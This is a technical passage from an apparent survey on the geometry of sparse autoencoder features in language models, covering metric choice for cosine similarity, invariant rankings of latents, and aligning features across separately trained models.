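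A second objective penalizes the user and item matrices separately, as weight decay does in deep learning. This leaves only rotations free, which do not change the cosines, so the cosines are fixed. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of semantic similarity. The same doubt applies to the values of an attention head, where weight decay also favours some scalings over others.

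Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replied that the problem is the training objective, and that keeping the item vectors at length 1 during training removes the freedom to stretch the axes. Normalizing them after training is too late, because their directions already depend on an arbitrary stretch. Bouhsine's proof overlooks cases where stretching one axis compensates for shrinking another. For example, the item vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first coordinates by 1.26 and their second coordinates by 0.63 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine to 0.6. The conclusion holds when the item vectors point in enough different directions to rule out such compensation.

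The remedy does not work for SAEs with unit-length columns. The unit-length constraint applies to the dictionary, but the stretch happens in the language model, so an SAE trained on stretched activations can also have unit-length columns.

### The causal inner product

We can choose a metric for its relation to meaning instead of relying on training to determine one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) starts from a model's last step, which takes the dot product of a context vector λ with a vector γ for each word in the vocabulary. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of Aᵀ preserves these dot products, and so the model's probabilities. Since training depends only on the probabilities, it does not identify an inner product, the generalized dot product from which we compute lengths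 and angles.

Park and colleagues represent a concept by a difference between word vectors, such as "queen" minus "king". They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because each combination has its own word ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). The change from English to French is not separable from the change from English to Russian. A causal inner product makes the directions of separable concepts orthogonal.

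To find one, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. This leads to the formula

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. When A changes the word vectors, it also changes their covariance, and the two changes cancel:

(Aγ)ᵀ (A Cov(γ) Aᵀ)⁻¹ (Aγ′) = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′.

The formula is still partly a choice, because an inner product on n dimensions has n(n + 1)/2 free numbers and orthogonality fixes only n(n − 1)/2 of them. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing the remaining n, so they take the simplest option.

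Decoder directions add to λ, not to γ, so the matching formula for them is d_iᵀ Cov(γ) d_j. This is the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the two latents' direct effects on the word scores, W_U d_i and W_U d_j. The corresponding cosine is the correlation between these two lists. In any basis, a correlation of 0.9 means that the two latents tend to raise and lower the scores of the same words.

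Park and colleagues tested their inner product on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, but related concepts, such as verb forms or pairs of languages, were not. They also added the male-to-female direction to the context vector for "Long live the". This raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing that of "King" relative to "king".

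Near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence that the inner product reflects meaning, because two random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even without causal separability. The steering result adds little, because adding any vector to λ changes the difference between two words' scores by exactly the dot product of that vector with the difference between their word vectors. The exceptions among related concepts are better evidence.

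Orthogonality is even less informative when we choose the metric to produce it. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) defines an "atomic inner product" that makes the directions of different basic units orthogonal. Such a metric exists for any set of linearly independent directions, including (1, 0) and (1, 1). If an SAE has more latents than dimensions, no metric can make all their directions exactly orthogonal, because an n-dimensional space can contain at most n mutually orthogonal directions.

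The survey also points out that Park and colleagues' formal result covers only the final layer. *FishBack* (2026) extends a similar idea to earlier layers with the metric

G = JᵀHJ.

J is the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes at the earlier layer alter the final vector. H is the covariance of the word vectors, weighted by the model's probability for each word, whereas Park and colleagues weight all words equally. The product d_iᵀGd_j does not change under any invertible change of basis A at the earlier layer, because each d becomes Ad and J becomes JA⁻¹, so A cancels. But G depends on the input, so the angle between two latents can vary with context.

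### Whitening and nearest neighbours

If the activations have covariance Σ, whitening multiplies them by Σ^(−1/2). Cosines between whitened vectors equal cosines between the original vectors under the metric Σ⁻¹. They do not change under any invertible change of basis, provided Σ is recomputed from the transformed activations.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) treats whitening as a canonical choice of coordinates. It is canonical only relative to a dataset, since different texts give different covariances. Whitening can also magnify minor variation. In a small network that Cain trained on handwritten digits, the variances along the main directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches the least variable of these directions about 49 times as much as the most variable one, even if its variation is mostly noise.

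To measure how much unwhitened cosines can change, Cain inserted an invertible matrix before the last layer of the digits network and multiplied that layer's weights by its inverse. All the predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between the hidden vectors of different images changed by 0.13 on average.

The images' nearest neighbours changed too. Cain compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after, dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 0.72. Two lists of ten with this overlap share about 8.4 members, so about 16 per cent of each list changed, rather than the roughly 28 per cent Cain describes.

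In a small image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, Cain varied the strength of the stretch. When the largest stretch was 20 times the smallest, the nearest neighbour changed for about 37 per cent of images. A pure rotation left all the cosines unchanged. These experiments used a site where any invertible matrix is a symmetry, so they do not show that residual-stream cosines are equally unstable. Cain notes that residual connections and normalizers may restrict this freedom in larger transformers.

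### Direction, firing and effect

Fixing the metric does not make the cosine a complete measure of similarity. In November 2026, Suvorikova and colleagues compared three measures: the cosine between decoder directions, the similarity of activations across inputs, and the similarity of effects on the output. They define activation similarity as

ρ = E(z_j z_k) / √(E(z_j²) E(z_k²)),

where E is the average over inputs. It is 1 if the activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together.

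The decoder cosine can be 1 when the activation similarity ρ is 0, as with the French prose and dialogue latents described earlier. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the cosine can also be 0 when ρ is 1, which happens if two perpendicular features always occur with equal strength.

To compare effects, suppose J now describes how small changes in x alter the model's output scores. Removing latent j's contribution then changes the output by approximately −z_j J d_j. If J is the same for every input, the average product of two latents' effects separates into a part that depends on their activations and a part that depends on their directions:

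causal similarity = ρ × cos(Jd_j, Jd_k).

Neither factor depends on the activation basis, because z does not change and J becomes JA⁻¹. If ρ is 0.5 and the cosine after applying J is 0.8, the causal similarity is their product, 0.4.

The cosine after applying J can differ greatly from the ordinary cosine. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the output depends only on the second coordinate, their effects are exactly opposite. In a real language model, J varies with the input, so the similarity no longer separates into two factors. The result is also only an approximation if removing a latent makes a large change. But latents that never fire on the same input still have a causal similarity of zero under this approximation, even if they have the same direction.

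### Decoder cosine in practice

Despite these counterexamples, decoder cosine carries some information about meaning in trained SAEs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that pairs of latents with a higher cosine had, on average, more similar automatically generated descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.42 in the pooled data, which leaves much of the variation unexplained.

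Zhang and Wang also found latents with similar directions that fire in different places. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74. One fired on 316 tokens and the other on 57, but they fired together on only 7. To compare their effects, Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither latent was active. The resulting changes in the output had a cosine of 0.94. The decoder cosine therefore reflected the latents' similar effects on the model, but not the difference in the words they respond to. Among pairs with similar decoder directions, about 21.5 per cent fired at largely separate positions.

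Decoder cosine is less reliable for tracing features from one layer to the next. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied latents at three places in Pythia-160M: the residual stream after layer 7, the output of layer 8's MLP block, and the residual stream after layer 8. They looked for pairs of latents, one from each of the first two places, that jointly predicted a target latent in the third. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution and measured the change in the target's activation.

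In 38,125 of the 262,735 combinations Droste and colleagues kept, this changed the target's average activation by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88 per cent of these strong cases, neither earlier latent had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the target, so a search using that threshold would miss them. A threshold of 0.4 would still miss 62 per cent of the strong cases. In Gemma-3-4B, the 0.7 threshold would miss 54 per cent, but the researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked combinations there.

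A high cosine still often indicated a strong effect. In Pythia-160M, 70 per cent of combinations in which the MLP latent and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7 showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5 per cent of all combinations. A search based on high cosines would therefore find mostly real connections but miss most of the connections that exist.

The misses occur partly because the cosine test uses the target's decoder column d_t, while the target's activation depends on its encoder row w_t. The MLP's output is part of the encoder's input, so removing a contribution z_u d_u lowers the target's pre-activation by z_u(w_t·d_u), apart from any rescaling of the SAE's input. The encoder-decoder pairing w_t·d_u is therefore more relevant for predicting whether one latent will activate another, and it does not depend on the choice of metric.

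## Which rankings of features and inputs can be trusted?

Researchers use activations to rank inputs for a single latent and to rank latents against one another. Rescaling the latents never changes the ranking of inputs for a given latent, but it can put the latents themselves in any order unless they are ranked by a quantity that is invariant under rescaling.

### Ranking inputs for one latent

Rescaling a latent preserves the ratios between its activations, and changing the basis of the model's activation space does not change the latent's activations. The list of a latent's top-activating passages is therefore the same in every equivalent copy of the model and the SAE.

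The multiplier has to be positive. In an SAE that allows negative activations, flipping a latent's sign turns its list upside down.

The order can also differ between SAEs whose encoders treat the length of x differently. The encoder that Naihin and Stambler trained scores an input by ‖x‖^a times a cosine. For example, one token might have a vector of length 100 and a cosine of 0.2, and another a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.8. With a = 1, as in a standard encoder, the scores are 20 and 8, so the longer vector ranks first. With their learned value of about 0.26, the scores are 0.66 and 1.46, and the order reverses. They suggest that features may differ in how much length they need, and that a feature for position may need more length than a feature for meaning.

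### Three latents

Suppose three latents fire on the same token:

| Latent | Activation | Column length | Contribution length | Output effect per unit of contribution | Output effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |

Ranking by activation and ranking by output effect both give A, B, C, while ranking by contribution length gives C, B, A. The first two agree only because of the units we happened to use. If we make A's column ten times as long and its activation a tenth as large, A has an activation of 1 and a column of length 2. Its contribution length is still 2 and its effect is still 6, but the ranking by activation is now B, C, A.

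Setting every column to length 1 does not fix the ranking by activation. The activations become 2, 4 and 6, which ranks the latents in the reverse of their order by effect.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) tested how far such rescaling can change a ranking of ordinary ReLU units. One common way to shrink a network is to remove the units whose activations vary least. Asiaee used this method to choose which 128 of the 256 units to keep in the last hidden layer of a small image classifier. Asiaee then multiplied each unit's activation by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, divided its outgoing weights by the same factor, and applied the method again. The rescaling changed the network's outputs by less than 0.00001, but the sets chosen before and after it shared only about 66 units, and two random sets would share 64 on average. When each unit's variance was multiplied by the squared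 length of its outgoing weights, the method chose the same 128 units every time.

Without the artificial rescaling, the two rankings worked almost equally well. When Asiaee swapped internal states between images, the half-sized networks predicted the same class as the original in 67.5 per cent of cases with the invariant ranking and 66.6 per cent with the other. The classifier's units apparently had similar scales after training.

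A ranking of latents can also avoid the problem by scoring each latent by a ratio of its own activations. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on all the layers of a model and ordered its latents by the average layer at which they fire. A latent with a total activation of 30 at layer 2 and 10 at layer 6 has an average layer of 3, and rescaling its activations doesn't change that average. The layers still need a common scale because residual-stream vectors grow with depth, so Lawson and colleagues standardized the vectors before encoding them.

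Dividing a change in activation by the latent's usual activation has the same advantage, and *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this to check its ranking by magnitude. But the quotient measures relative change, so a latent that goes from 1 to 2 outranks one that goes from 10 to 15, even if the second change has a larger effect on the model.

### What each quantity survives

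The table assumes that rescaling leaves the SAE's output unchanged, which in a TopK SAE requires the same latents to stay selected.

| Ranking quantity | Latent rescaling | Change of activation basis | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or maximum activation | Changes | Unchanged | Unit, choice of text |
| Firing frequency | Unchanged | Unchanged | Cutoff, sparsity, dictionary width, choice of text |
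| Contribution length | Unchanged | Same order under rotations and one overall scale | Metric, choice of text |
| Share of variance explained | Unchanged | Unchanged under rotations and one overall scale | Metric, overlap with other latents |
| Gradient with respect to the activation | Changes | Unchanged | Unit, choice of output |
| Gradient times contribution | Unchanged | Unchanged under any invertible matrix | Choice of output, accuracy for large changes |
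| Ablation effect | Unchanged | Unchanged under any invertible matrix | Choice of output, what replaces the activation |

Means and maxima depend not only on their unit but also on which tokens we include. Suppose one latent fires on 1 per cent of tokens with a mean activation of 10, and another fires on 5 per cent with a mean of 4. The first ranks higher if we average only over the tokens where each latent fires. Over all tokens, the second ranks higher, with a mean of 0.2 against 0.1. The maximum never falls as we add text, and a single unusual passage can determine it.

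### Counting how often a latent fires

A latent's firing frequency does not depend on the unit of its activations if any activation above zero counts as firing, but it can if activations must exceed a fixed positive cutoff. Suppose latent P has an activation of 0.3 on 5 per cent of tokens and 3 on another 1 per cent, while latent Q has an activation of 3 on 2 per cent. Counting everything above zero, P fires on 6 per cent of tokens and Q on 2 per cent. If we ignore activations below 1 as noise, P fires on only 1 per cent and ranks below Q. Multiplying P's activations by 10 then lifts its weak activations over the cutoff, so P fires on 6 per cent again and ranks above Q.

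The experimenter's sparsity setting also affects how often latents fire. In a TopK SAE, the frequencies of all latents add up to k, provided the selected activations are positive. Gerasimov and colleagues used k = 64 with 16,384 latents, so the average latent fired on 0.39 per cent of tokens. Doubling k would double this average, but the latents that often just miss selection would gain the most and could overtake others in frequency.

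A wider dictionary can change the ranking of features by how often they fire, because it can split one feature into several. For example, French ranks above legal language if its latent fires on 2 per cent of tokens and the legal-language latent fires on 1.5 per cent. If a larger SAE has separate latents for French prose and French dialogue, firing on 1.2 and 0.8 per cent of tokens, legal language ranks first, even though the model and the text are the same.

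Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared SAEs of different widths on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, keeping the average number of active latents about the same. In the SAE with 16,384 latents, 97 per cent fired on more than one token in 10,000, compared with 24 per cent in the SAE with 1,048,576. The number of latents firing this often still rose 15.6 times, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number whose estimated effect on the output exceeded a fixed threshold rose only 4.35 times, from 328 to 1,427. Part of this gap may come from splitting, since an influential latent can split into two whose effects each fall below the threshold.

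Sampling adds noise at the bottom of a frequency ranking. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 should fire about ten times, but counts between 4 and 16 would be normal.

### Why shares of variance do not add up

Rescaling does not change contribution length. Ranking latents by this length raises the question of what share of the activations' variance each latent explains, which has several answers when directions overlap.

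If we ignore the mean and take x = (2, 0), with two latents that each contribute (1, 0), removing either latent leaves a squared error of 1 out of a total of 4. Each therefore seems to explain 25 per cent, and their shares add up to only 50 per cent. If we instead start from nothing and add the latents one at a time, the first reduces the error from 4 to 1 and the second from 1 to 0, so the same latent explains 75 or 25 per cent depending on whether we add it first or second.

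Opposing contributions give stranger results. If the two latents contribute (3, 0) and (−1, 0), removing the first leaves an error of 9, or 225 per cent of the total. Suvorikova and colleagues write out the source of the discrepancy:

average of ‖x̂‖² = the sum of the latents' energies + 2 × the sum over pairs of E(z_j z_k) d_j·d_k,

leaving out the decoder offset. The second sum belongs to pairs of latents, so any division of it among single latents is a convention. Splitting each term equally makes the shares add up to 100 per cent, but in the last example they are 150 and −50.

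Energy still works better than frequency for ranking latents by their use in reconstruction. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) compares two rankings of the same SAE's latents, one by mean squared activation and one by firing frequency, by reconstructing activations from only the top latents in each. Mean squared activation, which equals energy if the columns have length 1, gave lower error at every cutoff tested.

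### Where an order can come from

Principal component analysis (PCA) orders its components by variance. But *Seven confluence principles*, a PCA study of atomic charges, notes that if two components have equal variance, any rotation of the pair is equally good. It also notes that doubling the values of one measured variable changes the components, unless the analyst first rescales all variables to the same variance.

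ICA does not determine the order or the variances of its sources. *The transcriptome dynamics of single cells during the cell cycle*, which applies ICA to gene activity, therefore concludes that one has to look at all the components, not just the first few.

Analysts can still order the sources by how much variance each contributes to the recordings. This variance is the counterpart of a latent's energy, and rescaling a source does not change it. But it depends on the sensors' units. Suppose one source adds 3 to the first sensor and another adds 1 to the second. If the second sensor is instead recorded in units one-tenth the size, its source adds 10 and ranks first. ICA finds the same two sources either way, and only their order reverses.

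When the data contain noise, fixing the units may not be enough to make a ranking trustworthy. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), the data then don't determine how much Gaussian noise to count as part of each source. Even after conventions settle the sources' order, scale and zero point, a source that contributes a variance of 4 in one valid account of the data may contribute 3 in another.

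Ranking by variance may also favour the wrong components. *Dimensionality Reduction and Channel Selection of Motor Imagery Electroencephalographic Data* applied ICA to EEG recordings from people imagining movements. Sorting the components by contributed variance usually put those from the front and sides of the head near the top, which made it hard to select the ones related to movement. The researchers therefore kept only frequencies between 8 and 30 Hz, where the relevant rhythms lie, and sorted by variance again.

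The latents of an ordinary SAE, like the components found by ICA, have no inherent order. Training a Matryoshka SAE gives them a partial order by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct x without the rest. Peter and Søgaard trained one with nested dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. Latents in such an SAE can't be moved freely between blocks, but their order within each block is still arbitrary.

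### Ranking by effect on the output

Let g be the gradient of some output, such as the log-probability of a word, with respect to x. The change in that output when latent j's contribution disappears is approximately

−z_j (g·d_j).

Rescaling the latent does not change this estimate, but it would change a ranking by g·d_j alone. A change of activation basis cancels out of g·d_j, just as it cancels out of the product of a Jacobian and d_j. The estimate is therefore unchanged by the stretches that an attention head's values allow, which can change contribution length.

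*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares gradient estimates of an ablation's effect with rankings based on how activations vary with the model's answers. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An activation-based method ranked one latent first for this kind of task and another 23rd. Removing the top latent barely changed the probability, although the vector it contributed was four times as long as the other's. Removing the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, which show the same pattern. Across four model-SAE pairs, the gradient predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for a linear probe on activations. The comparison somewhat disadvantages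 the probe, because it used only the last token and its predictions of zero earned no credit.

More text may not fix a ranking based on activations. Suppose two coordinates are equal on every natural input, but the output depends only on the second. The first then predicts the output perfectly, even though changing it alone doesn't affect the output.

Gradients are less reliable for large changes. Guo and colleagues also steered the model by adding latents' directions at the strength of their largest observed activations. Ranking by gradient put the most effective latent first in 16 of 28 cases, compared with 3 for the activation-based method. At five times that strength, most of the gradient estimates were wrong by more than half. In Gemma-2-2B, removing whole sets of latents had a larger average effect when the activation-based method chose them.

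Actual ablation avoids the approximation, but we have to choose what value to replace the latent's activation with. A latent with an activation of 10 on every token may rank first if we set it to zero, but it will rank last if we set it to its mean, because that changes nothing. Sarkar and Deka found that a gradient-based ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with one based on patching in activations from another input, 0.36 with one based on zero-ablation and 0.19 with one based on mean-ablation. The ranking also depends on whether we average the effects or their absolute values. A latent that raises a word's probability on half the inputs and lowers it equally on the rest has an average effect of zero, but a large average absolute effect.

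### When retraining changes the ranking

Reparameterizing an SAE doesn't change its latents' ablation effects, but retraining it can still change a ranking based on them. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the latents of TopK SAEs by how much the model's loss rose when they set each latent to zero. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in an SAE trained with another seed. Among 50 latents chosen at random, only 19 to 27 would lack a match.

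Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. In the middle layers they studied, these put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can represent that direction in many ways. For example, one latent along (1, 0) with an activation of 12 gives (12, 0), but so do two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with activations of 10 each, because their sideways parts, 8 and −8, cancel. Removing the first of the pair leaves (6, −8), which has a large sideways part that the model never produced. When Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways parts of the top latents in four models, they reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage.

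A TopK SAE gains only a free slot by using the single latent. A penalty on activations favours the single latent, because the activations then add up to 12 instead of 20. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs, which always have the penalty, the share was 95 to 100 per cent in all eight models tested. The problem also depends on the model. In the two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction holds less of the variance, 87 and 92 per cent of the top latents had a match even without the penalty.

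Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents matter less to the model. Delisle and Tan found the reverse only at the very top of the ranking. Over the whole dictionary, they too found that more important latents were slightly more likely to reappear, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.19.

One suggestion for an existing SAE is to leave out of the ranking any latents that point even partly along the dominant direction. This excludes 0.7 to 3.9 per cent of the latents, and 77.5 to 96 per cent of the new top 50 then have a match in an SAE trained from another seed. In GPT-2, the average effect of removing a top-50 latent falls from 0.097 to 0.013, so most of the apparent importance at the top of the original ranking belonged to latents that another seed would not have produced.

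## Can a feature in one model be compared with a feature in another?

Researchers often want to know whether two models have learned the same feature, for example whether a feature of a chat model existed before chat training. For separately trained models, the cosine between the two features' directions is a meaningful test of this only after researchers fit a map from one model's activation space to the other's.

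### No shared axes

Rotating a model's residual stream and adjusting its weights to match leaves its outputs unchanged, so the training text does not determine which direction represents French. The direction depends largely on the random initial weights. Suppose one model represents French along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1). The cosine between these directions is 0, even if the two features do the same job. If we rotate the second model by 90 degrees and adjust its weights, it computes the same function, but the cosine becomes 1 or −1, depending on which way we rotated it. A high raw cosine is therefore no better evidence than a low one that two features do the same job, and we can't compute a raw cosine if the models have different widths.

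Sweeney proves that no rule can find the right map between two models from their input-output behaviour alone, even if that behaviour is fully known. Rewriting one model in new coordinates changes the map but not the behaviour. An alignment therefore has to use the weights or the activations.

Latent activations do not depend on the activation basis, so researchers can run both models on the same text and correlate the activations of a latent in one with those of a latent in the other. They need a map only to compare directions, such as dictionary columns and steering vectors.

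### Equal outputs and nearly equal outputs

For the last layer, there is a theorem about when a linear map exists. Write f(x) for the final vector that a model computes from a text x, after the last normalizer, and g(y) for the output vector of token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give the same probabilities for every text, then

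f′(x) = A f(x)

for one invertible matrix A.

The proof compares pairs of tokens. The log of the ratio of the probabilities of tokens a and b is f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)), so this dot product must be the same in both models. If f has n entries, we take n pairs and make the differences g(a) − g(b) the columns of a matrix L, then build L′ from the same pairs in the other model. Then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), so f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. The columns of each matrix must be linearly independent, which requires at least n + 1 tokens, and language models have far more. The two networks may have different architectures below the last layer.

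In RMSNorm models, if we fold the gains into the output matrix, every final vector f(x) has a length of almost exactly √n, so A must preserve the length of each one. If the texts are varied enough, this makes A a rotation.

Roeder and colleagues compared GPT-2 models of four sizes and found that the last hidden layers were more linearly related across models than three earlier layers were. But separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal outputs don't guarantee linearly related representations. They measured the difference between outputs with the KL divergence, which averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighting each token by its probability in the first model, so differences on tokens to which both models assign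 very low probability hardly affect it.

Their construction uses this gap. The final vectors of texts with the same next token cluster around that token's output vector. The second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement, with the output vectors moved to match. Each text still leads to the right token, but the clusters have different neighbours. As the researchers lengthened the output vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for an exact linear relation, never rose above 0.001.

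They saw a similar rearrangement in image classifiers trained with different seeds. One classifier placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and another placed them between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were 1.18 and 1.19, but the canonical correlation between the two was only 0.55. These classifiers had to fit ten classes into two-dimensional final vectors, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens in language models. In tests on synthetic data, wider networks agreed more closely.

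A stricter measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that the final vectors are approximately linearly related if the models' logits, the scores from which they compute probabilities, are close enough. A small KL divergence implies close logits only if every probability is at least some τ, and then

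(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Language-model training minimizes cross-entropy, which differs from a KL divergence only by a constant. Two models can therefore both have nearly optimal losses without any useful guarantee that their features correspond.

Most work on features also concerns earlier layers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a study of a 28-layer model in which probing and steering worked best at layer 15. Nelson and colleagues, in their paper on statistical and structural identifiability, extend the theory to such layers. If two models have equal outputs and their later layers change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the earlier activations agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to √(2L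 + L²). This square root is 0 when L is 0, but already 0.46 when L is 0.1. The condition is hard to test, and it fails if some direction has no effect on the later layers, because the models can then differ along that direction without changing their outputs.

### One rotation between seeds

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether a single rotation can align models that differ only in their seed. The study used a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that processes bracket sequences, and nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. McCann trained an SAE on one model, applied it to another's activations, and measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse.

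Without alignment, an SAE trained on one model had negative explained variance on a second model's vectors at every internal site of the small transformers and at most sites in Pythia. McCann then ran both models on the same batch of text and used orthogonal Procrustes to find the rotation R that brought the second model's rotated vectors Rx′ as close as possible to the first model's vectors x. When the same SAE was applied to Rx′, its explained variance in the small transformers was within 0.025 of its value on the first model. In Pythia, it was between 0.85 and 0.99.

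The fitted rotations were about as far from the identity matrix, which leaves the axes in place, as random rotations would be. In 512 dimensions, the expected distance for a random rotation is about 32.00, and the average in Pythia was 31.99. McCann concludes from this and from the matrices' eigenvalues that the rotations are uniformly random. The evidence is not enough to show that, because moving every coordinate one position over, with the last moving to the first position, gives the same distance and evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann rules out reorderings of the coordinates, but not every other kind of structure. The result does support the claim that the models' axes have no obvious relation to each other.

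High explained variance is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In the small transformers, the SAE also explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in random Gaussian vectors that had the same mean and covariance as real activations but contained no features. A rotation that only matched the two models' directions of greatest variance could therefore recover much of the explained variance.

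A rotation recovers part of the correspondence between individual features, but far less than the reconstruction figures suggest. McCann encoded the same text from two Pythia models with one SAE and correlated each latent's activations across the models. The rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.07 to 0.25–0.44, depending on the layer. Between 15 and 51 per cent of latents had correlations above 0.5, depending on the site.

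Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. SAEs trained separately on different Pythia models had raw decoder cosines that averaged 0.91 to 0.93 after matching, far above chance. McCann explains this by saying that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated axes, but a decoder has to write its reconstruction in the same axes as the activations. The SAEs may have started from the same initial weights, with decoders that moved little during training. Whatever the cause, these high cosines are not good evidence that the models share features.

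Aligning the activations also does not show that the models use the same mechanism. In the small transformers, McCann aligned the models' weights, then used the effects of removing components from one model to predict the effects in another. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

### Relatives and strangers

Sweeney compared Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from separate pretraining runs and belong to different generations of the Qwen family. The measure was held-out R², the share of variance in one model's activations that a map from the other predicts on new text:

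| Map between the two models | Held-out R² |
|---|---|
| Keep the same coordinates | −0.971 |
| Reorder coordinates | −0.742 |
| Reorder coordinates and flip signs | −0.722 |
| Rotate | 0.146 |
| General linear map (ridge regression) | 0.467 |

This result need not contradict McCann's, because the two studies measure different things. Sweeney tests whether the mapped vector matches the other model's vector for the same token. McCann tests whether an SAE can reconstruct the mapped vector, whether or not it matches the other model's. For example, suppose the first model's vector for a token is (3, 0) and the second's, after rotation, is (0, 3). An SAE with a latent along each axis reconstructs (0, 3) perfectly, even though that vector is orthogonal to the first model's.

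The pairs of models differ too, since McCann's Pythia models share an architecture and a training set, while the two Qwen models also differ in their training. Unlike a rotation, a general linear map can correct for differences in scale and for directions that vary a lot in one model and little in the other, which may explain part of its advantage. The linear map still leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, so some of the difference is either nonlinear or specific to one model.

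A rotation preserves cosines, but if the best alignment is a general linear map, the cosine between features from two models also depends on which model's space we compute it in. With the threefold stretch from the earlier example, the same two features could have a cosine of 0.71 in one model's space and 0.32 in the other's.

A few individual coordinates did correspond. In the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, 15 of 1,536 coordinates matched the same partner with a consistent sign on each of four samples of text. In six of these pairs, the two coordinates had opposite signs. When Sweeney pushed both members of such a pair in matching directions, the changes in the models' outputs had an average correlation of 0.19, compared with −0.02 when the sign was ignored.

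Models with a common ancestor are much easier to compare. When Sweeney matched base models with versions that had received further training, 96.2 to 100 per cent of coordinates kept their original places. Matches this close can identify which model another was trained from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in every coordinate, but matched Qwen2-1.5B in only 0.2 per cent. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, and so from its axes, and usually doesn't change the weights enough to scramble those axes.

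A model can keep its coordinates through further training without keeping all its features. Sweeney applied an SAE for Qwen2.5-1.5B to a version of the model trained further on mathematics, and the normalized reconstruction error was 0.673, where 0 is perfect. Fitting a rotation first raised the error to 1.115. Leaving the axes unchanged is one of the possible rotations, so the fitted rotation must have improved the match between activations on the data used to fit it, even though it made the SAE's reconstruction worse. For related models, the original coordinates are therefore a sensible default, and any fitted map must be shown to work on new text and on its intended task.

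### One code for two models

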